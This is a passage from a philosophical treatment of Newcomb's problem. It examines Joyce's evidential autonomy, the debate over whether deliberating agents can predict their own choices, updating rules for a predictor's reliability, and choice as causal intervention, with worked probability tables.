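Joyce then describes deliberation as a gradual process in which the chooser's confidence in d*A* rises when *A* looks better than the alternatives and falls when it looks worse. If the options look equally good, the chooser is equally confident of each decision. Deliberation ordinarily ends when the chooser becomes certain of one decision. Joyce concedes that adjusting confidence this way would be wishful thinking if the beliefs did not make themselves true. Because they do, each increase in confidence is evidence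 that the increase was correct.

In this process, what the chooser wants affects what they believe they will do, but that belief must not become a reason for doing it. Joyce says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to take both boxes, so I should". He agrees with Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that the probabilities choosers assign to their own acts do nothing to justify a choice, but he thinks they are needed to explain how the choice comes about.

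### Setting aside the evidence about oneself

In 2007 Joyce named the resulting thesis *evidential autonomy*. He wrote that someone who is deliberating may "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess" about what she is likely to do. If a chooser has always taken the cautious option when gambling, an onlooker would be foolish to ignore that. The chooser may still ignore it while choosing, because whichever decision they reach will give them better evidence of what they will do.

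In a footnote, Joyce limited the thesis to acts that the person is deliberating about now and thinks depend entirely on their decision. It does not cover the results of later deliberation. A smoker may ignore their record when deciding whether to light the cigarette in their hand, but should consider it when wondering whether they will still be off cigarettes next year. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher whose work on probability Liu and Price compare with Joyce's, made the same distinction in 1929. He accepted that people can ask themselves "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating their future self as somebody else.

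This limit matters for Mackie's advice to become a one-boxer before the predictor's examination. Someone considering that plan on Monday has to ask what they will do in front of the boxes on Wednesday. They don't yet have autonomy over that choice, so their record of abandoning good intentions counts as evidence, just as anyone else's would. They become free to ignore that record only on Wednesday, after the prediction has been made.

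A chooser who ignores all this evidence need not also ignore the predictor, even though the predictor relied on the same kind of evidence. As with Schmidt's dwarfs, the chooser can be sure that the forecast will match the act without knowing which act it will be. Suppose a chooser thinks the forecast is 90 percent likely to be right, whichever act they perform. The table shows the stages as this chooser moves from leaning towards one box to being certain of taking both. The last two columns give the causal value of each act.

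| Probability of one-boxing | Probability of a full box | Probability of one-boxing, given a full box | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.988 | $820,000 | $821,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | $180,000 | $181,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The 90 percent never changes. What gives way is the number that Jeffrey needed to hold still, the probability of one-boxing given a full box, which drops from nearly 0.99 to nothing. So the chooser can accept everything that Nozick told them about the predictor and still move freely between the acts. (Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls this rule free updating, and contrasts it with a constrained rule that fixes the probability of each act given the state, much as Jeffrey did for the smoker.)

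Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row, so a causal decision theorist grows steadily more confident that they will do it. In the end, they take both boxes while thinking it 90 percent likely that the predictor expected this and left the closed box empty. Joyce sees nothing incoherent in a free chooser expecting to have been predicted.

An evidential decision theorist has the same freedom and can decide on one box, after which they should be 90 percent sure of finding the million. Evidential autonomy does not favour either act, but it matters to the dispute because it rules out Jeffrey's defence that the chooser is not really deciding. If the chooser is deciding, the evidential formula does recommend one box, and those who think that recommendation is mistaken can again use Newcomb's problem as a counterexample.

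Joyce supported evidential autonomy with remarks by other philosophers that he called "basically right", but one of those remarks seems to me too strong for his purposes. Huw Price had written that agents treat free actions as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". Taken literally, that would make the choice independent of the forecast, since the forecast is not one of its effects. The chooser could then learn nothing about the closed box from the predictor's record, and the argument for one-boxing would lack a premise it needs. Joyce needs only the claim that choosers may disregard evidence about *which* act they will perform, and he has to leave the link between act and forecast intact.

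### What the chooser must believe about the predictor

Joyce made that link part of the definition of a Newcomb problem in a chapter for the 2018 collection that Gallow reviewed. Gallow reports two of the definition's five conditions. Each possible act has a corresponding type of brain state, and the chooser is certain that they will perform the act if and only if they were in that state earlier. The chooser also believes that the prediction correlates with the earlier brain state.

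Together with efficacy, these conditions require the chooser to be certain that their act will match both their decision and a brain state from before they began to deliberate. They must therefore be certain that their decision will match that earlier state. In Gallow's version of the problem, the predictor is right only 60 percent of the time. A chooser who meets Joyce's conditions must attribute every error to the predictor misreading brains, and none to people choosing differently from what their earlier brain states indicated.

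Other contributors to the collection use the name "Newcomb problem" differently. José Luis Bermúdez applies it to a decision only if the evidential and causal theories disagree. Price and Liu argue that the chooser should regard the choice as causing the earlier prediction, which Joyce's definition rules out. Reuben Stern, who comes closest to the question of freedom, suggests that people who think they should take the extra money should also think that the predictor may be unable to foresee their choice. On his view, the predictor can still have a good record because most people do not choose in this unpredictable way.

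Joyce's definition implies that Stern's chooser does not face a Newcomb problem, but it does not show that the chooser is wrong about themselves. Someone who has spent an hour deliberating with pencil and paper might well doubt that their brain was already in the state matching their choice before they sat down. But Joyce can say that a chooser without this doubt can still decide. If they settle on one box, they will conclude that they had a one-boxer's brain all along, and likewise for two boxes.

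### The coin that announces its own result

Liu and Price ask why anyone should be entitled to ignore earlier evidence just because a belief makes itself true. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one face and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true. But if people know before the toss that the coin is heavily weighted towards heads, they would be silly to ignore this on the grounds that the sentence will be true either way.

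Because of this example, Joyce has to say when the freedom begins. After the choice, the old evidence is out of date, but so is the old evidence about the coin once it has landed. Before deliberation starts, the chooser seems to be in the position of someone about to watch the toss. Liu and Price therefore think Joyce must mean the time in between, when the chooser is forming the belief that, on Joyce's account, amounts to deciding. Even then, Joyce has to explain why evidence that was good a minute earlier no longer matters.

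They find one in the work of Richard Moran, a philosopher who studies self-knowledge. When people are asked whether they believe it is raining, they usually look out of the window rather than inspect their own minds. Moran calls this *transparency* and thinks it also applies to action. When people who are still undecided are asked what they will do, they answer by considering the reasons for each option. They could instead predict their choice from their habits, as they would a neighbour's, but then they would have stopped deliberating.

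On this explanation, Joyce's statement that choosers *need not* follow the earlier evidence is too weak, because choosers are no longer weighing evidence about themselves while they deliberate. The coin, by contrast, doesn't consider reasons, so nothing could replace the evidence about its weight as a way of arriving at the result.

Moran's explanation suits Newcomb's problem because it does not change the belief about the match. A chooser who looks outward, at the boxes and the money, will find that the predictor's record is one of the things to consider. Without asking whether they are a one-boxer, they can consider that one-boxers usually find a full box. An observer with a brain scan can still weigh the evidence that the chooser has put aside, just as an observer can still take the coin into account.

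### Whether anyone may believe what they like

Fernandes attacks the idea of epistemic freedom itself. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will decide to go to bed. She believes this, and as a result goes to bed, though she would otherwise have stayed up. Her belief made itself true, so by Joyce's standard she had epistemic freedom over it. Yet she formed it in an ordinary way, by taking somebody's word. If this belief counts as a decision, Joyce has counted the wrong things as decisions. If it doesn't, people have epistemic freedom over beliefs that are not decisions, so that freedom cannot be what makes decisions feel special.

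Joyce could point out that in his model confidence depends on how desirable the act is, whereas Tamsin's came from her partner's remark. Fernandes anticipates this kind of reply and argues that wanting to go to bed doesn't justify believing that one will, so adding desire to the account means giving up the attempt to explain free choice by what people are justified in believing.

The other objection concerns that justification. Tamsin finds out what her son Carlo expects for Christmas and buys it. Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he expects, so he has good evidence that if he came to believe he would get a toy bear, he would be right, and likewise for other presents. It doesn't follow that he is now justified in believing he will get a bear, and telling him about his mother's part wouldn't change that. Fernandes concludes, as several earlier critics of Velleman had, that a belief can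 be well supported once someone has it even if they weren't entitled to form it.

This is a good objection to the claim that choosers may believe *whatever they like*. The claim seems plausible because Tamsin, unlike Carlo, can settle the matter, but that is her ability to decide, described as an ability to believe. Fernandes illustrates the point with Raamy, who is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim into a crocodile-filled river, he would do it. He is also so frightened of crocodiles that he cannot form the belief, and he knows this. The belief would be self-fulfilling, but he does not feel free to swim. People get a sense of freedom from self-fulfilling beliefs only if they already seem able to form them, and once Joyce grants that ability, the story about justification adds nothing to the explanation.

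Fernandes prefers to explain the feeling of freedom by ignorance. On this account, people feel free to decide partly because nothing they know rules out either decision. The account implies that someone who already knows what they will do cannot sensibly deliberate about it, whereas on Joyce's view, Tamsin could accept a reliable report that she will go to bed and still sensibly deliberate about whether to go.

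Newcomb's chooser is seldom in that position, because they have not seen the forecast and their knowledge of themselves usually leaves both acts possible. To answer Jeffrey, Joyce needs only that such a chooser's confidence in each act can change while their belief that the forecast matches their act stays the same. He does not need the stronger claim that choosers may believe things against the evidence, except for a chooser who has conclusive evidence of their own choice and keeps deliberating. So his reply to Jeffrey survives Fernandes's objections, although his explanation of why choosers are free may not.

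### Mackie's worry again

This would not have reassured Mackie, who objected that something earlier fixes the choice. Permission to ignore evidence of that fact does not change it. Forming a belief has causes, like any other event. If an infallible psychologist can tell from someone's character which box they will take, the same psychologist can tell which belief about their decision they will form. Joyce's own definition requires the chooser to be certain that a matching brain state came first.

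According to Fernandes, Velleman thought that people are licensed to affirm various things about what they will do, and that they mistake this licence for a real possibility that they might do any of them. On that reading, epistemic freedom explains why choosers would *feel* free even if they were not. Joyce, by contrast, leaned towards compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier causes determine it, when he discussed a related case in 2009. He admitted, though, that he had no principled argument against the alternative.

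Efficacy answers part of Mackie's complaint. If the decision causes the act, the chooser can't skip the decision and wait to see what their hand does. But efficacy concerns only what follows from a decision, so a hypnotised chooser might have it too. Suppose the hypnotist implants a decision to take one box. That decision causes the act, and a decision to take both would have prevented it. The chooser may be quite sure of both facts, and may even be certain, correctly, that they are deciding to take one box.

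The better answer comes from the part of Joyce's account that has least to do with belief. In his model of deliberation, a chooser leans more towards an act when it looks better to them and less when it looks worse. That is true of Ana, but not of the hypnotised chooser, who would reach the same decision however the options looked.

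## Whether choosers can predict themselves while deliberating

Joyce's chooser always has some degree of confidence that they will take one box, and deliberation raises or lowers it. Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn think people who are still deciding should have no such degree of confidence. On their view, people cannot treat an act as an option and also assign a probability to performing it. Spohn argued for this in 1977. Levi defended it in several papers from 1989 on and gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

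Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis that people cannot predict their own choice while deliberating. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing is never certain that they will take a given option, or that they won't. The strong thesis is that they assign no probability at all to their taking it. A diner who is choosing between red and white wine and thinks they are 70 percent likely to choose red is consistent with the weak thesis but not the strong one. Levi holds both, in slightly different words, with the harmless exception that the diner can be certain of choosing one wine or the other. He applies them only to the choice a person is making now, so the diner can still assign a probability to ordering red tomorrow, and the waiter can assign one to the diner ordering red tonight.

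Spohn thought that almost anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things they can do or not do as they please. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes the remark and answers, "I don't." People who are deciding are uncertain what they will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty, so he thinks forbidding its use here would take a strong argument.

### The betting argument

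The main argument for the strong thesis comes from the way philosophers measure belief. In 1926, Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they will accept. If someone will pay at most $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, their degree of belief in rain is 0.7. He took a degree of belief to be the extent to which someone is prepared to act on the belief, rather than a feeling of conviction, and betting is one way of acting on it.

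Liu and Price show what happens when people bet on their own choices. Suppose gamble A pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and costs $8 if it lands tails, so accepting it is worth $6 on average. To measure how strongly the chooser believes they will accept A, someone offers them a side bet that pays one cent if they accept A and costs $3,000 if they decline.

| What the chooser does | Expected value |
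|---|---|
| Accepts A and takes the side bet | $6.01 |
| Accepts A without the side bet | $6.00 |
| Declines both | $0 |
| Declines A but takes the side bet | −$3,000 |

Anyone who risked $3,000 to win a cent by betting on rain would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure of rain. Taking the side bet here shows no such confidence, because the chooser controls whether A is accepted. The side bet just adds a sure cent to accepting A, and the chooser takes it because $6.01 is more than $6. If the side bet paid $7 for declining A, the chooser would decline A and collect the $7. The bet would then act as a bribe, and nobody would learn from it what the chooser had expected to do.

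Spohn made a similar point about odds. Suppose a diner prefers white wine but would order red for anything over $4 (the figures are adapted from Rabinowicz). The diner will take a bet on ordering red that costs $10 and returns $15, but not one that costs $4 and returns $6. Both bets have the same odds, but the first gains the diner $5 and the second only $2. Willingness to bet normally depends on the odds, but here it depends only on the gain.

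In Levi's version, he asks what a diner who prefers red wine would pay for a ticket worth $10 if they order red. If they can buy the ticket and order red as a single plan, they should be willing to pay any price up to $10. By Ramsey's measure, they are then certain that they will order red, and the weak thesis implies that white was never an option. The same would happen in every choice where one option is better, so there would never be an inferior option for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi would rather give up the probabilities choosers assign to their own options than accept this result.

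Rabinowicz objects that a diner with the slightest doubt about ordering red would not pay $10 for a ticket that returns $10 only if they order red. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if they might fail to swerve. Levi replies that the diner controls both the ticket purchase and the order, which leaves no room for doubt, and that a diner who has doubts is betting as a spectator and has stopped deliberating.

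Hájek's objection is stronger because he grants that the diner has this control. Someone who is sure they will choose rationally may still need time to work out which choice is rational, and until then they cannot rule out either wine. Levi's diner already knows that red is better, so he has very little left to deliberate about.

### Whether beliefs need bets

Rabinowicz accepts that deliberating people have no betting rates for their own options. He concludes that a probability is not always a betting rate, and Hájek agrees. Hájek is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would be much less confident, since he can picture himself still awake at five in the morning. The bet is a poor measure of his confidence because it changes that confidence, but this doesn't show that he had no opinion before anyone offered the bet.

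Joyce makes the same reply to Levi, that act credences are hard to measure but not incoherent. Levi had not quite called them incoherent, though. He allows that deliberating people could have them, provided they don't use them to set betting rates or to value their options, but he calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon".

The betting argument may also rule out too much. Levi never meant to forbid predictions about future choices, but if someone makes a side bet on what they will order next week, the bet also gives them a motive when they order. Rabinowicz considers a repair in which the bettor forgets the bet as soon as they make it, so that it can't influence the later choice. The argument would still apply to a choice made at the same moment as the bet, because the bettor would have no time to forget.

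For present choices, Rabinowicz has the diner agree to trade, for $7, a ticket that pays $10 if they order red, with no idea whether they will be the buyer or the seller. The agreement gives them no extra reason to order either wine. If they are cautious and judge it by whichever side would be worse for them, they will accept only if they think red exactly 70 percent likely, which makes $7 the fair price. At 80 percent, for example, the ticket would be worth $8, and selling it for $7 would lose them a dollar on average. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely have no idea which side they will be on, and under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty, the diner should refuse. But the example shows that an act credence could, in principle, affect what someone is willing to accept.

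The remaining objection is that these credences are useless. Spohn argued that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz replies that a useless belief need not be given up if it is harmless. If the diner had good evidence an hour ago that they would probably order red, starting to think about the menu does not undermine it. The belief may even save time, since an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely is hardly worth long thought. Rabinowicz reports Spohn's answer that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberation.

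### Joyce's three worries

Joyce lists three worries about allowing act credences. One is that they might encourage the fallacy of treating an act's likelihood as a reason to do it. He thinks we can prevent this just by leaving the probabilities of acts out of the calculation of any act's value.

When a predictor is involved, it is hard for choosers to keep their credences about what they will do from affecting their deliberation. In causal decision theory, the value of taking one box depends on how likely the chooser thinks the closed box is to be full, which depends on how likely they think they are to take one box. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't change which act looks better, because leaning towards one box raises the value of both acts by the same amount. It does in Death in Damascus, a case Rabinowicz discusses. Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting for a man in one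 of two places. As the man inclines towards one place, he becomes surer that Death is there, so the other looks better. Once he inclines towards that one, the first looks better again. He never reasons "I am likely to go there, so I should (or shouldn't)", but his credence about where he will go still affects which act looks better.

Another worry is that if choosers assigned probabilities to their own acts, acts would become indistinguishable from states of the world. Most decision theories assign probabilities to states, which the chooser is uncertain about, but not to acts, which are up to the chooser. Joyce answers that the two kinds of probability could be used differently, since only the probabilities of states would help determine what each act is worth.

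If that is the answer, these credences must serve a purpose in the theory, and the remaining worry is that they serve none. Joyce replies, as he did to Levi, that they help to explain how a decision comes about. Strictly speaking, the diner's credence about the decision provides this explanation in his model. Joyce also calls the credence about the act an epiphenomenon, though anyone with efficacy, the assurance that their decision will control what they do, has it automatically.

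Liu and Price point out that efficacy alone does not require either credence. A diner can be sure they will order red if they decide to, and still have no idea how likely they are to decide that. So the case for act credences depends on Joyce's model of deliberation, and someone who thinks an intention is not a kind of belief will not accept that model.

### A dispute about words

Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Ramsey kept beliefs and intentions apart. On his view, a belief should follow the evidence, and an intention to order red is not a response to evidence that one will order it. Joyce treats such an intention as partly a belief, but an unusual one that makes itself true.

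Levi says that people cannot predict their own choice while deliberating, by which he means that they can't form an opinion about it from evidence, as a spectator would. Joyce's thesis of evidential autonomy is close to this view, since it holds that people need not follow that evidence. Joyce also says that deliberation requires prediction, but he means that people come to believe they are deciding on something, and Levi never denied that people form intentions.

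Hájek's view is harder to fit into this reconciliation, because he objects to the gaps in credence themselves. If the strong thesis is correct, the diner's credence about red disappears when they open the menu and reappears when they close it, although they have learned nothing that would justify either change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75 percent sure that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and afterwards she walks round the garden thinking it over. A constable who reports during the walk that she is 75 percent sure and considering new evidence is wrong, because she has suspended her opinion while she thinks.

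Unlike Marple, the diner may have no new evidence. Liu and Price explain why deliberation is different with Moran's idea of transparency, which is that people answer a question about their own attitudes by considering what those attitudes are about. They imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose owner asks each morning whether they will have toast today and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The guest can answer the question about tomorrow by considering their habits. One morning the owner asks instead whether the guest will have toast and whether they expect to order it *today*. A guest who hasn't decided can answer the second question only by considering whether to have toast, which is what the owner had already asked.

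This also answers Hájek's point that choosers have more evidence about themselves than onlookers do. Choosers know their own past choices and can notice slight inclinations that nobody else can see. Liu and Price accept that choosers have a special way of finding out what they will do, by making up their minds. While choosers are making up their minds, they are not studying themselves as an onlooker would.

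The guest's phone might predict the order from past breakfasts while the guest is still thinking. If we count the guest and the phone as one agent, that agent has an act credence while deliberating. Moran would presumably not count the phone, since it shares no responsibility for the decision. Liu and Price treat this as a question of wording and leave it to the reader.

### What is still in dispute

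Even when everyone uses the words in the same way, some disagreement remains about whether a person who is still undecided can hold an opinion, based on evidence, about what they will decide. Vavova (2016), replying to Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks he overlooked the most plausible version of the crowding-out thesis. On that version, people who are deliberating cannot rationally take into account evidence about what they are likely to do, which could be true even if nothing is wrong with their having a credence about it.

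Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that people can be certain what they will decide and still go on to decide it. Someone is considering whether to adopt a child, and a close friend says they will. They trust the friend and say, "Yes, I know I will." But they have not decided, because they don't yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects them to. As they come to see the reasons that way, they need not stop believing the friend. If anything, they should become more confident that the friend was right.

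Hieronymi explains why this makes sense by distinguishing what is certain from what is out of a person's hands. A genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, so the outcome is uncertain even though the patient has no decision to make about it. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but depends on a decision. This distinction gives another reason to doubt Mackie's view that a choice is idle once something earlier has fixed it.

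Hieronymi agrees with Levi that a prediction cannot replace a decision. If scientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain to make them go for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer can confidently predict the walk. But to make the volunteer walk *intentionally*, the scientists must still make them decide to walk, and knowing that you will decide isn't the same as deciding. The volunteer can also use the prediction in their reasoning, by setting off early to avoid waiting for the chip. That isn't quite the fallacy Joyce warned against, since the volunteer uses the prediction that they will walk at some point only as a reason to walk now.

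The adoption case is a good counterexample to the weak thesis, and so to the strong one. It also counts against Liu and Price's stronger claim that deliberating people move out of "the evidential space altogether". Transparency explains why the friend's word doesn't settle whether adopting is a good idea, but not why the person would have to stop believing the friend while thinking about that. Liu and Price could reply that the belief has been sidelined and that calling it a belief is a matter of terminology. But as Hájek says, people have plenty of beliefs they are not attending to, and the person would still have this one if somebody asked.

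### The predictor and the chooser

The dispute about self-prediction doesn't affect whether the predictor can succeed. Everyone in it accepts that other people may assign probabilities to what a deliberating person will do. The arguments for banning self-prediction depend on the bettor being able to make the bet come true, or on the question of what one will do turning into the question of what to do. Neither applies to predictions about somebody else. A spectator who bets that the chooser will take one box can't win the bet by taking the box himself. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, separates the debate about self-prediction from the claim that deliberation limits what others can predict.

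Levi thinks that choosers must not assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, and that this ban shows Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of each *choice* given the forecast, but the argument for one-boxing depends on the probability of each *forecast* given the choice. To calculate the second from the first, the chooser must know how likely each forecast is, which also determines how likely they are to take one box. Suppose that nine out of ten forecasts of each kind come true. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the chooser must be 50 percent likely to take one box. If the probability of a one-boxing forecast is only 10 percent, they must be 18 percent likely to take one box.

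The objection depends on how the story describes the predictor. If the chooser knows from the record how often one-boxers and two-boxers each found a full box, they already have the probabilities the argument needs. Ramsey noted in 1929 that people can have a degree of belief in one thing *given* another without any definite degree of belief in the other. A chooser can therefore think the box 90 percent likely to be full if they take only that one, and 10 percent likely if they take both, without any opinion about which they will do. They can then calculate the value of each act with the evidential formula. Levi himself accepts theories that value options in this way, and Rabinowicz thinks evidential decision theory can do the same.

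The strong thesis does stop the chooser from saying how likely the closed box is to be full. Rabinowicz gives a general formula, which in this case becomes

P(one-boxing) = (P(full) − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1).

A chooser who thinks the box 82 percent likely to be full, for instance, must be 90 percent confident of taking only that box. If choosers may not assign a probability to their own act, they may not assign one to the box being full either. Hájek finds such consequences hard to believe. Suppose he is deciding whether to spend his holiday in Italy or Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he chooses Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he may not have an opinion about whether she will worry.

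In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis can still tell which act is better. They can't calculate either act's expected value, but two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of a full box. In Death in Damascus, they can't tell which act is better, because that depends on a probability they don't have.

If Hieronymi is right, a chooser in Newcomb's problem may rely on a friend's prediction too. Suppose the friend convincingly predicts that the chooser will take one box. The chooser can then conclude, before deciding, that the closed box is 90 percent likely to be full. For an evidential decision theorist, this case is like the adoption, because the friend has predicted what the theorist thinks they ought to do. A causal decision theorist who believes the friend must expect to give up $1,000 against their better judgment.

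## Whether the predictor's record applies to someone who reconsiders

The predictor's record is about other people, unlike a friend's forecast, which is about the chooser. A chooser who has begun to change their mind may therefore wonder whether the record still applies to them. Mackie's last-minute switcher showed that a predictor may do well with steady people and badly with those who waver. A predictor who read only first inclinations would be right 99 percent of the time if 99 people in 100 stuck to their first inclination. A predictor who followed people's thinking to the end could have the same record and be just as good with people who switch. So besides knowing the 99 percent figure, the chooser needs to judge how their own changes of mind affect the forecast's accuracy.

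### Deliberation in stages

A model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives an exact form to Joyce's picture of deliberation as a gradual shift in confidence. The model divides deliberation into stages. At each stage, the chooser leans further towards an act that looks better than their present prospects and adjusts their other beliefs to fit. The new beliefs may change what the acts are worth, so the chooser compares the acts again. Joyce considers the chooser to have decided once further stages would change nothing.

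One of Skyrms's rules multiplies the probability of each act by the act's value, then divides by the average value of the acts, weighted by their probabilities. A causal decision theorist who starts out undecided and thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so the average is $500,500. The rule raises their probability of two-boxing from 0.5 to about 0.5005. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, they must apply the rule roughly 600 times to become 90 percent confident that they will take both boxes.

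Nobody deliberates like that, and Joyce calls the talk of stages a crutch, since what matters is where the process settles. Armendt (2019) argues in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that this matters because a rational choice should draw on everything relevant that the person believes when making it, and how far they already lean towards an act can be relevant.

### Which figure stays at 99 percent

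The model has no rule for how the chooser should adjust their other beliefs. Suppose the record shows that the predictor forecast one-boxing for 500 people, of whom 495 took one box, and two-boxing for another 500, of whom 495 took both. Then 99 percent of one-boxers found a full box, and 99 percent of the people with a full box took only that box. A chooser who is evenly divided, as this population was, can apply both figures to themselves. If they come to lean nine to one towards two-boxing, the figures conflict and they can keep only one.

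Under *free updating*, the chooser keeps the probability of each forecast given the act. The million is 99 percent likely if they take one box and 1 percent likely if they take both, so its probability is now

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108.

Under *constrained updating*, they keep the probability of each act given the forecast. Someone with a full box has a 1 percent chance of taking both, and someone with an empty box has a 99 percent chance. If *m* is the probability of the million, then

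0.9 = 0.01*m* + 0.99(1 − *m*),

which makes *m* about 0.092. The last two columns of the table show how likely the constrained chooser thinks the predictor is to be right about them, given each act. Under free updating, both figures are always 0.99.

| Confidence in two-boxing | Million, free | Million, constrained | Right if they one-box, constrained | Right if they two-box, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
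| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.092 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.010 | cannot occur | – | – |

Under either rule, the chooser remains 99 percent sure that the forecast will match their act, but the rules differ on whether the predictor's reliability depends on which act they perform. A free updater considers the predictor equally reliable whichever act they perform, even after changing their mind. A constrained updater who has come to favour two boxes considers the predictor more reliable if they take both and less reliable if they take only one.

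The constrained chooser also cannot become more than 99 percent confident of two-boxing, because even when they are certain that the box is empty, they must still allow for the 1 percent of people with empty boxes who take only the closed one.

Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every stage under both rules, so a causal decision theorist can tell which act is better without choosing between the rules.

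### Free updating and free will

The rules give different results in Murder Lesion, the main case in Joyce's 2009 talk. The philosopher Andy Egan devised it as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Killing a king would do a great deal of good, but an assassin who shoots and misses will suffer for it. In Joyce's version, 30 percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss and gives 70 percent of them the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10 percent of them shoot.

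The assassin starts out thinking they probably lack the lesion, so shooting looks better. As they lean towards shooting, the lesion seems more likely and shooting looks worse. They settle where the lesion seems 50 percent likely and the two acts look equally good. At that point, the probability of shooting is 0.60 under free updating and 0.40 under constrained updating. Joyce thinks an assassin in that state may rationally do either, so the two updating rules differ only in which act the assassin ends up leaning towards.

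Joyce connects the rules with two views of free will. The free rule seems to him to suit a libertarian, who thinks that earlier events do not determine free acts. A libertarian assassin reasons that since they are more inclined to shoot than most people, they must be more likely to shoot whether or not they have the lesion. The constrained rule suits a compatibilist, who thinks "I'm nobody special" and that without the lesion their chance of shooting is still 10 percent, however inclined they feel. Joyce prefers the constrained rule for this case but does not claim to have ruled out the other.

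The rules are less closely connected to free will than their labels suggest. They differ over what a growing inclination is evidence of. The free rule is correct if the inclination bears on the forecast only by making the act more likely. This would be true of a predictor who foresees how people's thinking will end, even if earlier events determine everything. The constrained rule is correct if the inclination bears on the act only by revealing what the predictor forecast. This is hard to believe of someone with efficacy, because their inclinations help produce the decision that controls what they do.

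The constrained rule has another drawback in Newcomb's problem. According to Joyce, deliberation ends only when every act that still has some probability looks equally good. A constrained chooser can never give one-boxing a probability below 0.01, although it is always worth $1,000 less than two-boxing, so they can never finish deliberating. They are in much the same position as Jeffrey's smoker, who could not become sure of either continuing or quitting. A person who can pick up both boxes has good reason to prefer the free rule, and so to expect the predictor to be as reliable about them as about anyone else.

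### Choice as an intervention

Neither rule breaks the link between act and forecast, but a chooser who regards their choice as an *intervention* does. In causal modelling, an intervention is an outside cause that makes something happen independently of whatever normally causes it. Stern's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the example of Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is normally a sign of fatigue. If Moriah dyes her skin yellow, and her iron level has nothing to do with her decision, the colour is not evidence of whether she will be tired.

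In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek trace much of the dispute between the two decision theories to the difference between the probability of an outcome given an event and its probability given an action to bring that event about. If the choice in Newcomb's problem is an intervention, the common cause behind the forecast no longer affects the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the forecast. The chooser who leans nine to one towards two-boxing can then leave the probability of the million at 0.5, rather than lowering it to 0.108 or 0.092. With that probability unchanged, even the evidential formula favours taking both boxes, by $1,000.

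It is hard to justify regarding oneself as intervening. Stern argues in *The Chances of Choices* that choosers who do so have to believe that the predictor can't predict them, while the record gives them no reason to think they are exceptions. A two-boxer can reply that only interventions are genuine choices and that advice about choosing applies only to them. On this view, choosers should set aside the possibility that they are not intervening, even if they think it very likely.

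In the dissertation, Stern rejects that reply and argues that it matters why the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor is right 95 percent of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. Choosers do not control the air pressure, so these errors give them no reason to think that their choice is free of its usual causes. They should therefore use the 95 percent figure, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000.

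In another version, 10 of every 100 choosers temporarily have libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor is right about the other 90 and, by luck, about 5 of the 10, so it is again right 95 percent of the time. Each chooser should be 10 percent confident that their choice is an intervention. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 if the choice is an intervention, and one-boxing is better by $999,000 if it is not. Weighted by probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, one-boxing is better by $899,000 on average.

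The answer is the same as before, because the record already includes the predictor's failures with the ten. The mere possibility of being one of the unpredictable few gives a chooser no reason to discount the record. They would need a good deal of evidence that they are one of them. Stern calculates that if the predictor is 95 percent accurate about choices that are not interventions, a chooser must be roughly 99.9 percent confident of intervening before two-boxing is the better choice.

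Stern disagrees with philosophers who would say that a chooser who cannot intervene has nothing to decide, and quotes Michael Dummett's answer to Mackie. Dummett wrote that the thought that a psychologist already knows what he will do "may fill me with despair", but that it neither helps him to decide nor excuses him from deciding.

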